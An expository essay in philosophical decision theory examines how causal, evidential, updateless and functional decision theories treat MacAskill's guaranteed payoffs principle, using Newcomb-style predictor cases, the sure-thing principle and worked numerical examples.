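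An agent may press a white or a black button with either hand, and she receives whatever is in the box of the same colour. A predictor who wants to frustrate her guessed which colour she would choose, put $100 in the other box, and left the guessed one empty. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor scanned only half of her brain, and is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand and 50% of the time about people who use their left.

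Whatever the boxes contain, pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, so each left-handed act is dominated. But people who press with the right hand find the $100 one time in ten and average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use the left average $50. Spencer and Wells think the agent should use her left hand.

This resembles the argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers also end up richer. The reply there is that one-boxers usually choose in a room with over $1,000,000 in it and two-boxers in a room with $1,000, so the difference in wealth comes from the rooms. In the Semi-Frustrater, everybody chooses in a room with $105 in it, and people who use their right hand still do worse. A committed causal decision theorist could insist on using the right hand anyway. But if the boxes are open, the agent can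 see where the $100 is, and everyone who accepts MacAskill's principle will agree that she should press that box's button with her right hand and collect $105.

Choosing the dominant option can also be a mistake for an agent who has no time to notice that it is dominant. In another of Spencer and Wells's cases, a firefighter must choose one of three doors. The right-hand door is better than the others in every state, but she has lost the card with her calculations. She remembers that the middle door has an expected value of 9, and that one of the remaining doors has 10 and the other 0. They think she should take the middle door. MacAskill's principle doesn't conflict with this, because she isn't certain what each door would yield.

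### The sure-thing principle

A rule for choosing under certainty can be extended to uncertainty if there is a way to combine the choices an agent would make in different states. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed one in 1954. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells his example. A businessman is thinking of buying a property whose value depends partly on the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. He concludes that he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win.

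Savage's *sure-thing principle* generalises this. If a person would prefer act f to act g whether she learned that an event B obtains or that it does not, she should prefer f to g without knowing about B. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that "finds such ready acceptance". But he didn't make it an axiom, because it refers to knowledge, which his system left undefined. As Baccelli and Hartmann note, he used it informally to motivate several axioms, including P2, which makes preferences between two acts independent of the states where they agree.

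The principle needs a restriction for the same reason that dominance does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the election to a mayoral one in which buying the property would help the Democrat win. In a made-up example, the property will earn the businessman $10,000 whoever wins, a Democratic mayor would cost him $100,000, and buying raises the Democrat's chance from 40% to 60%. If he knew who would win, he would be $10,000 better off buying. But before the election, buying has an expected value of $10,000 − 0.6 × $100,000 = −$50,000, and not buying has an expected value of −0.4 × $100,000 = −$40,000, so he should not buy.

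Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where states are independent of acts, in the evidential sense. Pearl thinks this excludes too much. Suppose women seek a certain treatment more often than men do. Sex and treatment are then statistically dependent, but the treatment doesn't change anybody's sex, so if it helps women and helps men, it helps people in general. Pearl therefore requires only that the act not *change* the probability of B:

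P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)).

Here P(B | do(f)) is the probability of B if somebody brings f about, which may differ from the probability of B given the news that f happened.

In 1972, the statistician Colin Blyth found a less obvious failure, which the new condition deals with. Invented records of 200 patients illustrate it. Among 100 who took a drug, 64 of the 80 with a mild illness recovered, as did 4 of the 20 with a severe illness. Among 100 who did not take it, 18 of the 20 with the mild illness recovered, as did 24 of the 80 with the severe illness. A gambler bets a dollar that a randomly drawn patient recovered, and she chooses which group the patient is drawn from. She would prefer the group without the drug if she knew that the patient would have the mild illness (90% recovered, against 80%) or if she knew that the patient would have the severe one (30% against 20%). But if she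 doesn't know which illness the patient will have, she should choose the group that took the drug, where 68 recovered, against 42 in the other group.

Her choice has no effect on any patient's health, but it changes the probability that the patient she bets on had a mild illness, from 20% to 80%, so Pearl's condition isn't met. Blyth recalled in 2015 that Savage was at first concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl says it was a counterexample to the principle as Savage had worded it.

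Pearl presents his condition as a straightforward repair, but whether to use his or Jeffrey's is the main issue in Newcomb's problem. Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle applies there because the agent's choice doesn't change the probability that box B is full, while Jeffrey's doesn't apply because her choice is evidence about the box.

### From certainty to dominance

MacAskill's principle and the sure-thing principle together imply dominance. If there are finitely many states K₁, …, Kₙ, all live and all independent of the acts, and a is better than b in each, then a is better than b overall.

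1. If the agent learned that Kᵢ obtains, she would be certain of the state and of what each act yields in it. By the guaranteed payoffs principle, she should then prefer a to b. This holds for every i.
2. Suppose she knows only that K₁ or K₂ obtains. On learning K₁ she should prefer a, and on learning that K₁ is false, which leaves K₂, she should also prefer a. By the sure-thing principle, she should prefer a already.
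3. Suppose she knows only that K₁, K₂ or K₃ obtains. She should prefer a on learning that it is one of K₁ and K₂, by step 2, and on learning that it is K₃, by step 1. By the sure-thing principle, she should again prefer a already.
4. Repeat this, adding a state each time. After n − 1 uses of the sure-thing principle, all the states are included, and she knows no more than she did at the start. She should therefore prefer a to b, and she should not choose b.

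Each version of the sure-thing principle yields a dominance principle with the same independence condition. Pearl's version yields dominance for states that are causally independent of the act, and Jeffrey's yields it for states that are evidentially independent of the act.

The proof assumes that learning the state does not change the rest of the problem. But if a predictor has also forecast what the agent would do on learning that K₁ obtains, the agent faces a different problem after learning it, at least according to those who think such forecasts matter.

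A person can also accept the conclusion and reject the sure-thing principle. Some theories of choice are designed this way because of an example from the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, somebody draws one of 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
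| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is a sure million, and prefer D to C, because both are long shots and D pays more. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under Savage's axiom P2, a preference between two acts should not depend on the tickets where they pay the same, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

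Theories that permit Allais's pattern reject P2 and, with it, the sure-thing principle in the form that allows ties. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, for example, lets a cautious agent give a gamble's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. If an act has only one possible outcome, there is nothing to reweight, so the act's value is the utility of that outcome. An agent who follows Buchak's theory and sees that the ticket is number 7 therefore takes B for its $5 million, as MacAskill's principle requires. His principle does not apply before the draw, even though A guarantees $1 million, because the agent does not yet know what B would pay.

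Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) discusses an intermediate rule, *stochastic dominance*. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff x, it is at least as likely to yield x or more, and for some x it is more likely to. Tarsney calls the rule "an extremely modest principle of rational choice", and by itself it seems to let an agent be as cautious or as reckless as she likes. Neither A nor B stochastically dominates the other, because A is likelier to pay at least $1 million and B is likelier to pay at least $5 million. But a certain $50 stochastically dominates a certain $20. A theory can therefore permit Allais's preferences, forbid choosing stochastically dominated acts, and satisfy the guaranteed payoffs principle.

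Whether anyone should permit Allais's preferences is a separate dispute. Expected utility theorists defend a condition called *independence*, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, she should prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same probability of Z. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, argues for a variant of this condition from fairly weak assumptions about sequential choices, and uses it against Allais's preferences. If the argument works, it supports the principle that takes an agent from certainty to dominance, but MacAskill's principle does not depend on this support.

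### Newcomb's problem in three steps

The proof gives the classic case for two-boxing when there are just two states, box B full and box B empty:

- If the agent knew that B was full, she should take both boxes, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000.
- If she knew that B was empty, she should take both boxes, for $1,000 rather than nothing.
- B is either full or empty, so she should take both boxes without knowing which.

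The claims about a full box and an empty box are applications of the guaranteed payoffs principle. The conclusion follows by Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle. Each theory's verdicts are these:

| | B known to be full | B known to be empty | Contents unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both | both | both |
| EDT | both | both | B alone |
| FDT, if the prediction was about a closed box | both | both | B alone |
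| FDT, if the prediction was about a visibly full box | B alone | both | does not arise |

A CDT agent accepts the whole argument. An EDT agent accepts the part about known contents but rejects the conclusion, because her choice is evidence about what is in a box she can't see into. She can still accept Jeffrey's version of the sure-thing principle, which doesn't apply here.

Where FDT agents reject the argument depends on what the predictor forecast. If the predictor modelled only what the agent would do with B closed, and a friend then looks inside and tells her that it is full, she takes both boxes like everyone else, because the predictor never modelled her response to this news. In the transparent problem, the predictor modelled her response to seeing a full box, so she takes only B if she sees that it is full. FDT therefore conflicts with MacAskill's principle only when the predictor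 forecast what the agent would do with the knowledge that makes her certain of the payoffs. EDT does not conflict with the principle in either case.

Spencer and Wells reject causal dominance, so they need another argument for two-boxing. They illustrate theirs with three closed boxes. The middle box contains $9. One of the outer boxes contains $10, and the other is empty. The $10 box is the best choice, but the agent doesn't know which box it is, so that fact can't guide her, and she should take the $9. In their sense, actual value can guide an agent only if she is in a position to know of some act that it has the highest actual value, and would still be in that position on the supposition that she performs it.

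In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what either act would yield, but she knows that taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more, and she still knows this when she supposes that she takes both. In the Semi-Frustrater, by contrast, supposing that she presses a button makes her think that the money is behind the other one. Their argument therefore requires a stronger principle than MacAskill's, one that applies even when an agent knows how her acts rank but not what they would yield. An EDT agent will reject the stronger principle for that reason, though she can still accept that known payoffs settle a choice.

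### Paying not to look

EDT's verdicts have an awkward consequence. Suppose the agent in the original problem can look into box B for free before she chooses. The predictor has forecast her final choice and is right 99% of the time, whether or not she looks.

An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, as MacAskill's principle requires. Looking is therefore evidence that the predictor expected her to take both and left B empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as in the original problem, $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she leaves the lid shut and takes B alone. So she would pay up to $979,000 not to look, even though the contents are already fixed and nothing she could see would hurt her. David Lewis complained that EDT's followers manage the news, as she does here by paying not to look.

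The behaviour conflicts with a famous result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. An agent who learns the answer to a question can pick the best act for each answer, whereas one who doesn't must pick a single act for all of them. If the possible answers are E₁, …, Eₘ, then

Σ P(Eⱼ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eⱼ) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(Eⱼ) · EU(a | Eⱼ).

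The left side is the value of deciding after looking, and the right side is the value of deciding without looking. The inequality holds because the average of the best values can't be less than the best of the averages. But the inequality compares these two values only if P(Eⱼ) is the same on both sides. An EDT agent's credence that B is full is 99% given that she declines to look and takes B alone, and 1% given that she looks.

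Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind the proof. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, argue that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only as a way to do this. An EDT agent who looks into box B takes both boxes whatever she finds, so her act wouldn't depend on the answer. By their standard she has no reason to look, which makes EDT's advice not to look less odd than it first appears.

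This makes refusing a free look easier to defend. Paying a fortune to refuse one is harder to defend, because the agent pays only because she foresees that she will follow the guaranteed payoffs principle. If she were sure to take B alone on seeing it full, looking would no longer be bad news. Looking would also not be bad news if the predictor had forecast only what she would do with the lid shut. She could then look, find the million and take both boxes.

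A CDT agent wouldn't pay to keep the lid shut, because she takes both boxes either way and thinks looking doesn't affect the contents. But she would pay to avoid some other decisions.

### Spencer's Guaranteed Principle

In Spencer's terms, a decision *guarantees* $n if the agent knows of some option in it that would yield $n, and it *forces* $n if she knows that every option in it would yield $n. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to one that forces a smaller sum.

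Spencer derives the guaranteed payoffs principle from the idea that extra options do a rational agent no harm. A room whose only option is an envelope with $40 is better for her than a room where she can only get $35. If two closed boxes are added to the room with the envelope, she needn't take either, so the room should be at least as good as before and still better than the $35 room. Spencer restricts this idea to perfectly rational agents, because someone with a brain lesion that made her choose the worst available option would have good reason to avoid rooms with bad options.

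Spencer calls his case of the two rooms Two Rooms, and its predictor the Frustrater. Room 1 pays $35, and the payoffs in Room 2 are these:

| | Predicted box A | Predicted box B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Takes envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Let p, q and r be the agent's credences that the Frustrater predicted box A, box B and the envelope. A CDT agent holds these fixed once she is in Room 2. Box A is worth 100q + 50r to her and box B is worth 100p + 50r. These values add up to 100(p + q + r) = 100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and she never takes the $40.

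Outside the rooms, she foresees this. She now predicts her later choice of a box, and can take account of how well the Frustrater knows her. If the Frustrater is almost infallible, she expects to pick an empty box, and Room 2 is worth about $0. Less extreme figures give a similar result. Suppose p = q = 0.4 and r = 0.2, and that she has a 20% chance of taking the full box if the Frustrater did predict one of the boxes. Room 2 is then worth 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, which is less than $35. So she enters Room 1 and breaks the Guaranteed Principle.

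She could escape if "enter Room 2 and take box A" were a single act she could choose from the corridor, because CDT would value that act, or the corresponding one for box B, at $50 or more. Spencer denies that there are such acts, holding that in the corridor she can only choose a door. She can't escape by randomising either, because in Spencer and Wells's envelope-and-boxes case the agent may be unable to do it, or the Frustrater may punish her severely for trying.

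Spencer doesn't claim that an agent is irrational just because another series of choices would have left her better off. In a variant of Ahmed's case in which an agent takes one box or two and then bets on the predictor, a CDT agent may make a pair of choices that guarantees a $15 loss when another pair would have guaranteed a $25 gain. Spencer considers both of her choices rational. If her credence that the opaque box holds money is one half, her earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, each doing best by its own credences whatever the other does. He finds no such conflict in Two Rooms. If the agent's earlier and later selves think each box equally likely to hold the $100, both value taking a box in Room 2 at $50, which is more than Room 1 pays.

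None of this violates MacAskill's principle, which doesn't apply while the boxes are closed. If the boxes are open and a CDT agent can see $100 in box A, she takes box A. When the boxes are closed, EDT and FDT agents satisfy Spencer's principle. They expect any box they choose to be empty, so they would take the envelope, and they enter Room 2 for its $40. Spencer allows that one-boxers might still object to his principle because it resembles causal dominance.

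If the Frustrater never errs, the two principles can even conflict. A CDT agent in the corridor is then certain that Room 1 would bring her $35 and that Room 2 would bring her nothing, because she is certain that she would take an empty box there. Spencer and Wells favour a broader reading of certainty, which requires only that she know what each option would yield. On that reading, she should take the $35. Spencer agrees that this is sensible given her dispositions, but he thinks it is a mistake to be disposed to leave the envelope.

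## Why causal and evidential decision theory satisfy it

When an agent is certain of the state, CDT and EDT both give each act an expected utility equal to its utility in that state. Both proofs are short, but EDT's doesn't cover acts the agent is certain she won't perform, and it fails if she is only nearly certain of the state.

### The formulas and the proofs

Let U(a) be the expected utility of act a under CDT, and V(a) its expected utility under EDT. As in the comparison of dominance rules, they are sums over all states K:

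U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K)

V(a) = Σ P(K | a) · u(a, K).

CDT requires states that the agent cannot influence, so David Lewis used *dependency hypotheses* as states. Spencer defines these as maximally specific propositions about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present choice. For the moviegoer with the extortionist, "the windshield will be broken if and only if I refuse to pay" is close to a dependency hypothesis. If she is certain of it, paying costs her $10 and refusing costs her $1,000, so she should pay.

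Suppose that P(K) = 1. Every other state has credence 0 and adds nothing to CDT's sum, as long as utilities are finite. So U(a) = u(a, K) for every act a.

For EDT, suppose also that P(a) > 0. The probability that the agent performs a while K is false can't exceed the probability that K is false, which is 0. So P(K and a) = P(a), and

P(K | a) = P(K and a) / P(a) = P(a) / P(a) = 1.

The other states again contribute nothing, so V(a) = u(a, K). Under both theories, the act with the highest expected utility is therefore the best act in K, as the guaranteed payoffs principle requires.

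The same reasoning applies to any theory that maximises expected utility, whatever kind of supposition it uses. Let Pₐ(K) be an agent's credence in K on the supposition that she performs a. The theory satisfies the principle if an agent who is certain of K remains certain when she supposes a, so that Pₐ(K) = 1 whenever P(K) = 1. If supposing a instead shifts some credence to other states, as it can in FDT, the theory can violate the principle. For example, let the agent be certain of K, and let a be worth 1 in K and a huge loss in the other states, while b is worth 0 in all of them. Then a is better in K, but a large enough loss makes its expected utility negative, and the theory recommends b.

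### The transparent Newcomb problem

An agent who sees the million in box B is certain that it is full, and her credence stays at 1 given either act. Under both theories, taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,001,000 and taking B alone is worth $1,000,000.

An agent's act is still evidence about the predictor. If she takes both boxes, she learns that the predictor made a mistake, but the mistake does not reduce her payoff.

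If the predictor is infallible, the agent gives credence 0 to taking both boxes when B is full. The proof for EDT then doesn't apply, because it divides by P(a).

### Acts with credence 0

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the equation behind EDT requires the act to have a credence above 0. Yudkowsky and Soares have the EDT agent ignore acts with credence 0. EDT can then violate the guaranteed payoffs principle even in a very simple case. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, both in plain view, and is certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 has credence 0, so she doesn't consider it, and she takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that an EDT agent with extreme enough priors might do anything, whatever she knows about the world.

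CDT avoids this difficulty if the act and the state together fix the outcome, because the agent can then read u(a, K) off the decision table. Spencer's version of the CDT formula also allows states that leave the outcome partly to chance. It uses credences conditional on both the act and the state, so it too needs a repair when the act has credence 0.

One might reply that no rational person would be certain of taking the $1. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if she had credences about her choice at all, she would be certain of taking the $100. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she takes the $100. She can accept the bet and then take the $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $10 for it. If her credences match the prices at which she would bet, she is certain that she will take the $100. Levi thinks this would make the theory of choice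 pointless, because the agent would already have ruled out every option that is irrational according to the theory. He concludes that a deliberating agent should have no credences about which option she will choose.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objected to an earlier version of this argument that an agent may be willing to buy the bet and take the $100 as a package but not to buy the bet on its own, because she may doubt that she will take the $100. Levi replies that if the package is one of her options, she cannot have such doubts. But even if he is wrong and she is certain that she will take the $100, EDT's gap does no harm, because the only act she leaves out is the one the principle forbids, though the gap does matter when she is certain that she will choose badly.

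One simple repair is to say that a deliberating agent never gives credence 0 to an act that is open to her. The proof for EDT then covers every act. Rabinowicz counts Richard Jeffrey among those who accept a thesis of this kind. Levi's version is weaker because he distinguishes credence 0 from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, it is logically possible that the proportion of heads never settles at one half, but the probability of this is 0. An agent could similarly treat an act as a serious possibility and still give it credence 0, so Levi's version doesn't extend the proof to every act.

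If Levi and Spohn are right that the agent has no credences about her options, P(a) is missing. Rabinowicz suggests that she could still have credences *given* each act, provided that someone could fill in the missing numbers consistently. The proof works if they can do so with P(a) above 0 and P(K) = 1. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Alan Hájek warns that such gaps would threaten conditional probability and decision theory, though he denies that deliberation creates them. *Heart of DARCness* defends the gaps as a familiar and harmless feature of updating.

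Rabinowicz also points out that an agent's conditional credences can commit her to a credence about her own act without her intending it. Suppose she thinks in Newcomb's problem that B is 99% likely to be full if she takes it alone and 1% likely if she takes both boxes. Suppose she also thinks that she is 99% likely to take B alone if it is full and 1% likely if it is empty. Let x be her credence that she takes B alone and y her credence that B is full. Then x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y) and y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), and the only solution is x = y = 0.5. So to have no credence about her act, she must lack some of these conditional credences.

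A more technical repair treats conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) takes this approach and lists two others. One gives surprising events infinitesimal probabilities, and the other uses a sequence of probability measures, with the later ones serving as fallbacks. P(K | a) can then have a value even if P(a) = 0, but nothing guarantees that the value is 1. For example, an agent might be certain that the $100 note is genuine only because she is certain that she will take the $1 instead. Conditional on taking the $100, she might think the note is a forgery.

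EDT therefore satisfies the guaranteed payoffs principle only if we add to the theory the requirement that P(K | a) = 1 for every available act a. This requirement is reasonable if the agent is certain because she has looked in the box, since a surprising choice wouldn't change what she saw.

### When the agent is nearly certain

The proofs assume credence 1. MacAskill suggested a near-certainty version for readers who object to this assumption, but he did not formulate one. A natural version, the *near-certainty principle*, compares the advantage of an act in the likely state with the most the agent could lose if she is wrong about the state.

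Suppose P(K) = 1 − e, where e is the agent's doubt. Suppose that act a is better than act b by g in state K, and that R is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities in the decision. Then:

If (1 − e)g > eR, do not choose b.

For example, an agent can take an envelope with $20 or one with a $50 note that has a 1% chance of being a worthless forgery. The $50 note is worth $30 more if genuine, and no two outcomes differ by more than $50. Since 0.99 × $30 = $29.70 exceeds 0.01 × $50 = $0.50, she should not take the $20. If e = 0, the condition is g > 0, and the principle becomes MacAskill's.

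CDT satisfies the near-certainty principle. In K, a is better than b by g, which contributes (1 − e)g to the difference in expected utility. In the other states, which have a total credence of e, a is worse than b by at most R. So

U(a) − U(b) ≥ (1 − e)g − eR > 0.

The proof doesn't work for EDT because e measures the agent's doubt before she supposes anything about her act, whereas EDT uses her credences given each act, which can be very different. Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem puts figures on the earlier worry about cosmic rays. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, and if a ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, in which case she would lose $900 overall. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1. But she is nearly certain that no ray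 has hit her, and if none has, the $100 is better by $99, so taking the $1 violates the near-certainty principle.

A defender of EDT could say that the agent in this case has a strange view of herself. A predictor can produce a similar result with more ordinary evidence.

### A box that looks empty

The following example and its arithmetic do not come from the literature. Box A contains $1,000. The agent can see into box B, but she misperceives its contents 5% of the time, so that a full box looks empty or an empty one looks full. A predictor with 99% accuracy forecast what the agent would do if B *looked empty*, and put $1,000,000 in B if and only if the forecast was that she would take B alone. Before looking, the agent has a credence of 0.001 that she would take B alone if it looked empty.

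She looks, and B seems to be empty. Her prior credences in the four ways this could have happened are:

| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes B alone | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0000495 | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0000095 |
| She takes both | 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0004995 | 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9395595 |

The total is 0.940118. The entries for an empty box add up to 0.939569, so her credence that B is empty is 0.939569 / 0.940118, or about 99.94%, and her doubt e is about 0.000584.

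If B is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking B alone, so g is $1,000. The payoffs range from $0 to $1,001,000, so R is $1,001,000. Since (1 − e)g, about $999, is greater than eR, about $585, she should not take B alone by the near-certainty principle. A CDT agent would also take both boxes, because she values them at $1,584 and B alone at $584.

An EDT agent evaluates each act using the probabilities in its row of the table. Given that she takes B alone, the probability that B is full is 0.0000495 / 0.000059, or about 0.839, so taking B alone is worth about $839,000. Given that she takes both, the probability that B is full is 0.0004995 / 0.940059, or about 0.00053, so taking both is worth about $531 + $1,000, or roughly $1,530. She therefore takes B alone, although she was about 99.94% sure that it was empty.

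Neither of EDT's values would change if her prior credence in taking B alone were 0.3 or 0.9. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a philosopher who considers this a virtue of decision theories in general, because it would be absurd for the merits of an act to depend on how likely the agent is to perform it. But how sure she is that B is empty does depend on what she expects to do, since she is sure of it mainly because she is sure that she will take both boxes.

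An evidential decision theorist might reply that this agent doesn't know she follows EDT. If she did, she would expect to take B alone and would be about 84% confident that B was full, so the near-certainty principle would no longer apply. To meet this reply, suppose instead that the predictor forecast what she would do if B *looked full*, and that B does look full. Her prior credence that she would take B alone in that case is 0.999. By the same arithmetic, she is now about 99.94% sure that B is full, so the near-certainty principle again requires her to take both boxes. EDT values B alone at about $999,500 and both boxes at about $162,000, because if she takes both, B is probably empty despite looking full. She therefore takes B alone, as she expected.

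Another reply is the *tickle defence*, which Huttegger examines in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A sophisticated agent can examine her own beliefs and desires before she acts. Once she has noticed which way they incline her, the act itself may give her no further evidence about the state, and EDT's advice would then match CDT's. Huttegger argues that this works given the right model of deliberation. The defence would make EDT satisfy the near-certainty principle here, but the EDT agent would then also take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem.

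Self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR Blackmail, another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying shows that she has no termites. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she pays even if she already knows that she will. Suppose she is 99.99% sure that she will pay, and so equally sure that she has no termites. If she has none, paying wastes $1,000. Since 0.9999 × $1,000 is about $1,000 and 0.0001 × $1,001,000 is about $100, by the near-certainty principle she should not pay.

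### What this means for MacAskill's reply

Evidential decision theorists have to reject the near-certainty principle as stated, so it can't serve as a premise that CDT and EDT share, as MacAskill's own principle can.

A narrower rule would restore the agreement between CDT and EDT. Suppose the agent's doubt about K is at most e *given each available act*, and that g > 2eR. Under either theory, an act's expected utility then differs from its utility in K by at most eR. Since a is better than b by g in K, and the two differences total at most 2eR, a also has the higher expected utility.

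In the transparent Newcomb problem, an EDT agent takes both boxes if her eyesight is good enough. Suppose B looks full, the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing this, and her eyes are wrong once in a million times. Given that she takes both boxes, her probability that B is empty is about 0.0001. She then values both boxes at about $1,000,900 and B alone at almost exactly $1,000,000, so she takes both. FDT still recommends taking B alone. EDT would also recommend this if her eyes were wrong more often than about once in 100,000 times.

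The narrower rule doesn't help MacAskill in Bomb, because he made the predictor so accurate. Suppose the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she seemed to see a bomb in Left, and that her eyes and the note together mislead her one time in a billion. If she takes Left, either the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake or there is no bomb, and the second is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. An EDT agent therefore takes Left to save $100, unless burning to death is worse for her than losing 10¹⁷ dollars. MacAskill's claim that EDT recommends Right depends on his stipulation that she is certain there is a bomb in Left.

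## Why updateless and functional decision theory reject it

CDT and EDT agents evaluate each act with the credences they have when they choose, and they remain certain of the state when they suppose an act. A UDT agent uses the credences she had before she observed anything, so her later certainty doesn't affect the calculation. An FDT agent supposes that her decision function returned something different, and in that imagined situation, a box that she can see is full may be empty.

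Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an act in a form that covers EDT, CDT and FDT alike:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Here x is everything the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of outcome o in the hypothetical scenario where she performs a after observing x. The theories differ only in what the arrow means. If a theory violates the guaranteed payoffs principle, its arrow must give some weight to outcomes in states the agent knows are not actual.

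### Choosing a policy by the prior

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, by Wei Dai, describes the agent as a computer program that receives a string of data X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. For each possible output, the program works out how the worlds in its prior would unfold if it returned that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The program has no separate step of Bayesian updating, in which an agent gives credence 0 to the worlds her evidence rules out and scales up the rest. It may ignore a world where it never receives X only if nothing in that world depends on what it would do with X.

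*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally restates this rule, along with a revision that Dai called UDT1.1. Under the revision, the program chooses a whole policy instead of an output for the input it has received, which helps when copies of the program have to coordinate. Suppose two copies, labelled 1 and 2, each receive $10 if they press different buttons. A program that considers only what to do on reading "1" has to guess what its copy will do on reading "2", whereas choosing the policy "left for 1, right for 2" guarantees the money.

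The value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all possible histories E,

where M(f, E) is the probability that history E would unfold if the program followed f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value. On observing X, she performs f*(X), the act that f* assigns to X. As McAllister notes, the search for f* does not depend on any input, and a program that remembers f* has no more expected utilities to calculate. An observation determines which line of the policy the agent follows, but it cannot change how the policies compare.

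In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can respond in two ways to a full box B and in two ways to an empty one, so she has four policies. The predictor forecasts only her response to a full box, and is right 99% of the time whatever that response is.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| B alone | B alone | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
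| both | both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| both | B alone | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to take B alone if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Taking both when B is full would add $1,000 to the payoff in that situation but cut the probability of the situation from 99% to 1%. So a UDT agent who sees the million doesn't take the $1,000, although she is certain that taking it would make her richer. If B is empty, she takes the $1,000, as the principle requires, because the predictor didn't consider what she would do in that case when deciding whether to fill B.

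A much less accurate predictor would be enough. If she is right with probability q, the best policy is worth more than always taking both boxes when 999,000q exceeds 1,000,000(1 − q), or when q is above about 50.03%.

### Supposing a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with this formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the average weighted by probability. G is a graph of which facts depend on which. The term FDT(P, G, x) on the right is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own decision function on input x. She can refer to this output before she knows what it is. Pearl's *do* operator sets the variable to a, recalculates everything that depends on it according to G, and leaves the rest unchanged.

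In CDT's formula, the agent sets a variable for her physical act, not for the output of a function as an FDT agent does. She also restricts her probabilities to the possibilities that fit x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to decide which variable to set.

Suppose an FDT agent sees a full box and considers taking both. She sets her output on seeing a full box to "both". In G, the prediction depends on this output, and the contents of B depend on the prediction. With probability 0.99, the predictor foresaw "both" and left B empty. The agent then sees an empty box, so her act depends on a separate variable, her output on seeing an empty box. If that is also "both", she gets $1,000. With probability 0.01, the predictor made a mistake, B is full, and she gets $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is $11,000. The same calculation for "B alone" gives $990,010, so she takes only B and leaves the $1,000.

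These are the values from the policy table, and in this problem an FDT agent behaves just like a UDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent also chooses policies, but they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

An FDT agent who sees the million can be as sure as anyone that it is there, but she bases her choice only on her hypothetical about the box.

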